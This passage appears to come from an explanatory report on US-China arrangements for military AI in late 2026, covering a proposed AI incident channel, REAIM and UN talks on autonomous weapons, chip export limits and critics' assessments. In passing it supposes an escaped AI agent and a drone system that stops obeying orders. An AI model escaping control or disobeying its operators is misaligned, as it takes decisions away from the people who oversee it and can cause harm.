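The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows what a channel can do if both sides use it. The two governments set it up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It began as a teletype link, which gave each side a written text to translate carefully, though people often call it the red telephone, a name Berkowitz notes some have also given the new channel. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in June 1967, the Soviets could see American aircraft heading for the area but could not have known their purpose. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to help the ship.

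A drone incident would leave less time to respond than the escaped agent would. If an American drone boat turned toward a Chinese destroyer, the destroyer's captain might have two minutes to decide whether to fire. A message sent through the two capitals would arrive too late, so the crews would need a radio frequency and a standard phrase for reporting that a system had stopped obeying orders. Such rules would fit better in the military memorandum than in the AI channel. If the AI channel connected to the militaries, they could use it afterward to explain the failure.

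### Positions at REAIM and the United Nations

The two governments have been less willing to accept rules in larger groups. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the first summit, in The Hague, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. Neither endorsed the declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

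The declaration at A Coruña, which was not legally binding, affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI. This is close to what Bessent described nine months later. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. That may explain why the US and China would consider a principle with each other that they would not sign in Spain. Each cares mainly about what the other does, so a promise from Spain or South Korea would do little to reassure either.

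In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, governments at United Nations talks in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The agreement, reached on November 21, followed 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

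These talks work by consensus, so the United States and China both had to allow the decision, and either can block the final text. The drafting will be a good test of the Shenzhen understanding because both governments can use it to define human involvement. If Trump and Xi really agreed that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, their diplomats should readily support a sentence saying so. An objection from either government, even to a nonbinding version, would mean the understanding was probably never more than a general sentiment.

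### New chip limits in the same week

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The limits took effect on the day of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures between the two leaders, including a brief hug, but also big unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls.

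Bessent saw no contradiction between competing with China to build better AI and agreeing on a limit to how both countries use it. He said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and also that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The week's events partly support him, since the summit went ahead despite the new chip limits and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety.

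The understanding was easy to separate from competition because it required neither side to give anything up. A promise to test new military AI for a year before fielding it would have been harder to keep separate, since each government would have worried that the other was using the year to catch up.

### Useful or empty

Supporters of the new arrangements tend to value the regular contact more than any particular promise, and their case does not depend on China or the United States giving up a weapon. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management might make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between the two leaders would. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with non-sensitive technical information, although he warns that distrust could hinder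 it, according to EconoTimes.

The understandings are also open to criticism. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* described the Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Two months later, the channel still had no public definition of an incident, the military memorandum was apparently unsigned, and the only basis for the one promise about weapons was a television interview.

The critics seem right about human involvement so far, because a government could keep its promise on this without changing any of its weapons. Their case against the incident channel is weaker because it mostly concerns details that officials could settle in a few meetings. Neither government would have to inspect the other's software, and both would gain from avoiding a war over an accident. If the channel still has no staff or definitions a year from now, critics can fairly call it empty.

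Neither arrangement has visibly slowed the military use of civilian AI. Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Pentagon set new deadlines for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Nothing in Bessent's account would forbid this, because a drone command can keep a human involved in every major operation and still buy drones from technology companies at any pace.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they are likely to settle the planned tariff cuts there and decide what happens to their tariff truce. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced an agreement on AI for that meeting. The military memorandum would be the easiest agreement to finish, because the two sides have been negotiating it since at least September.
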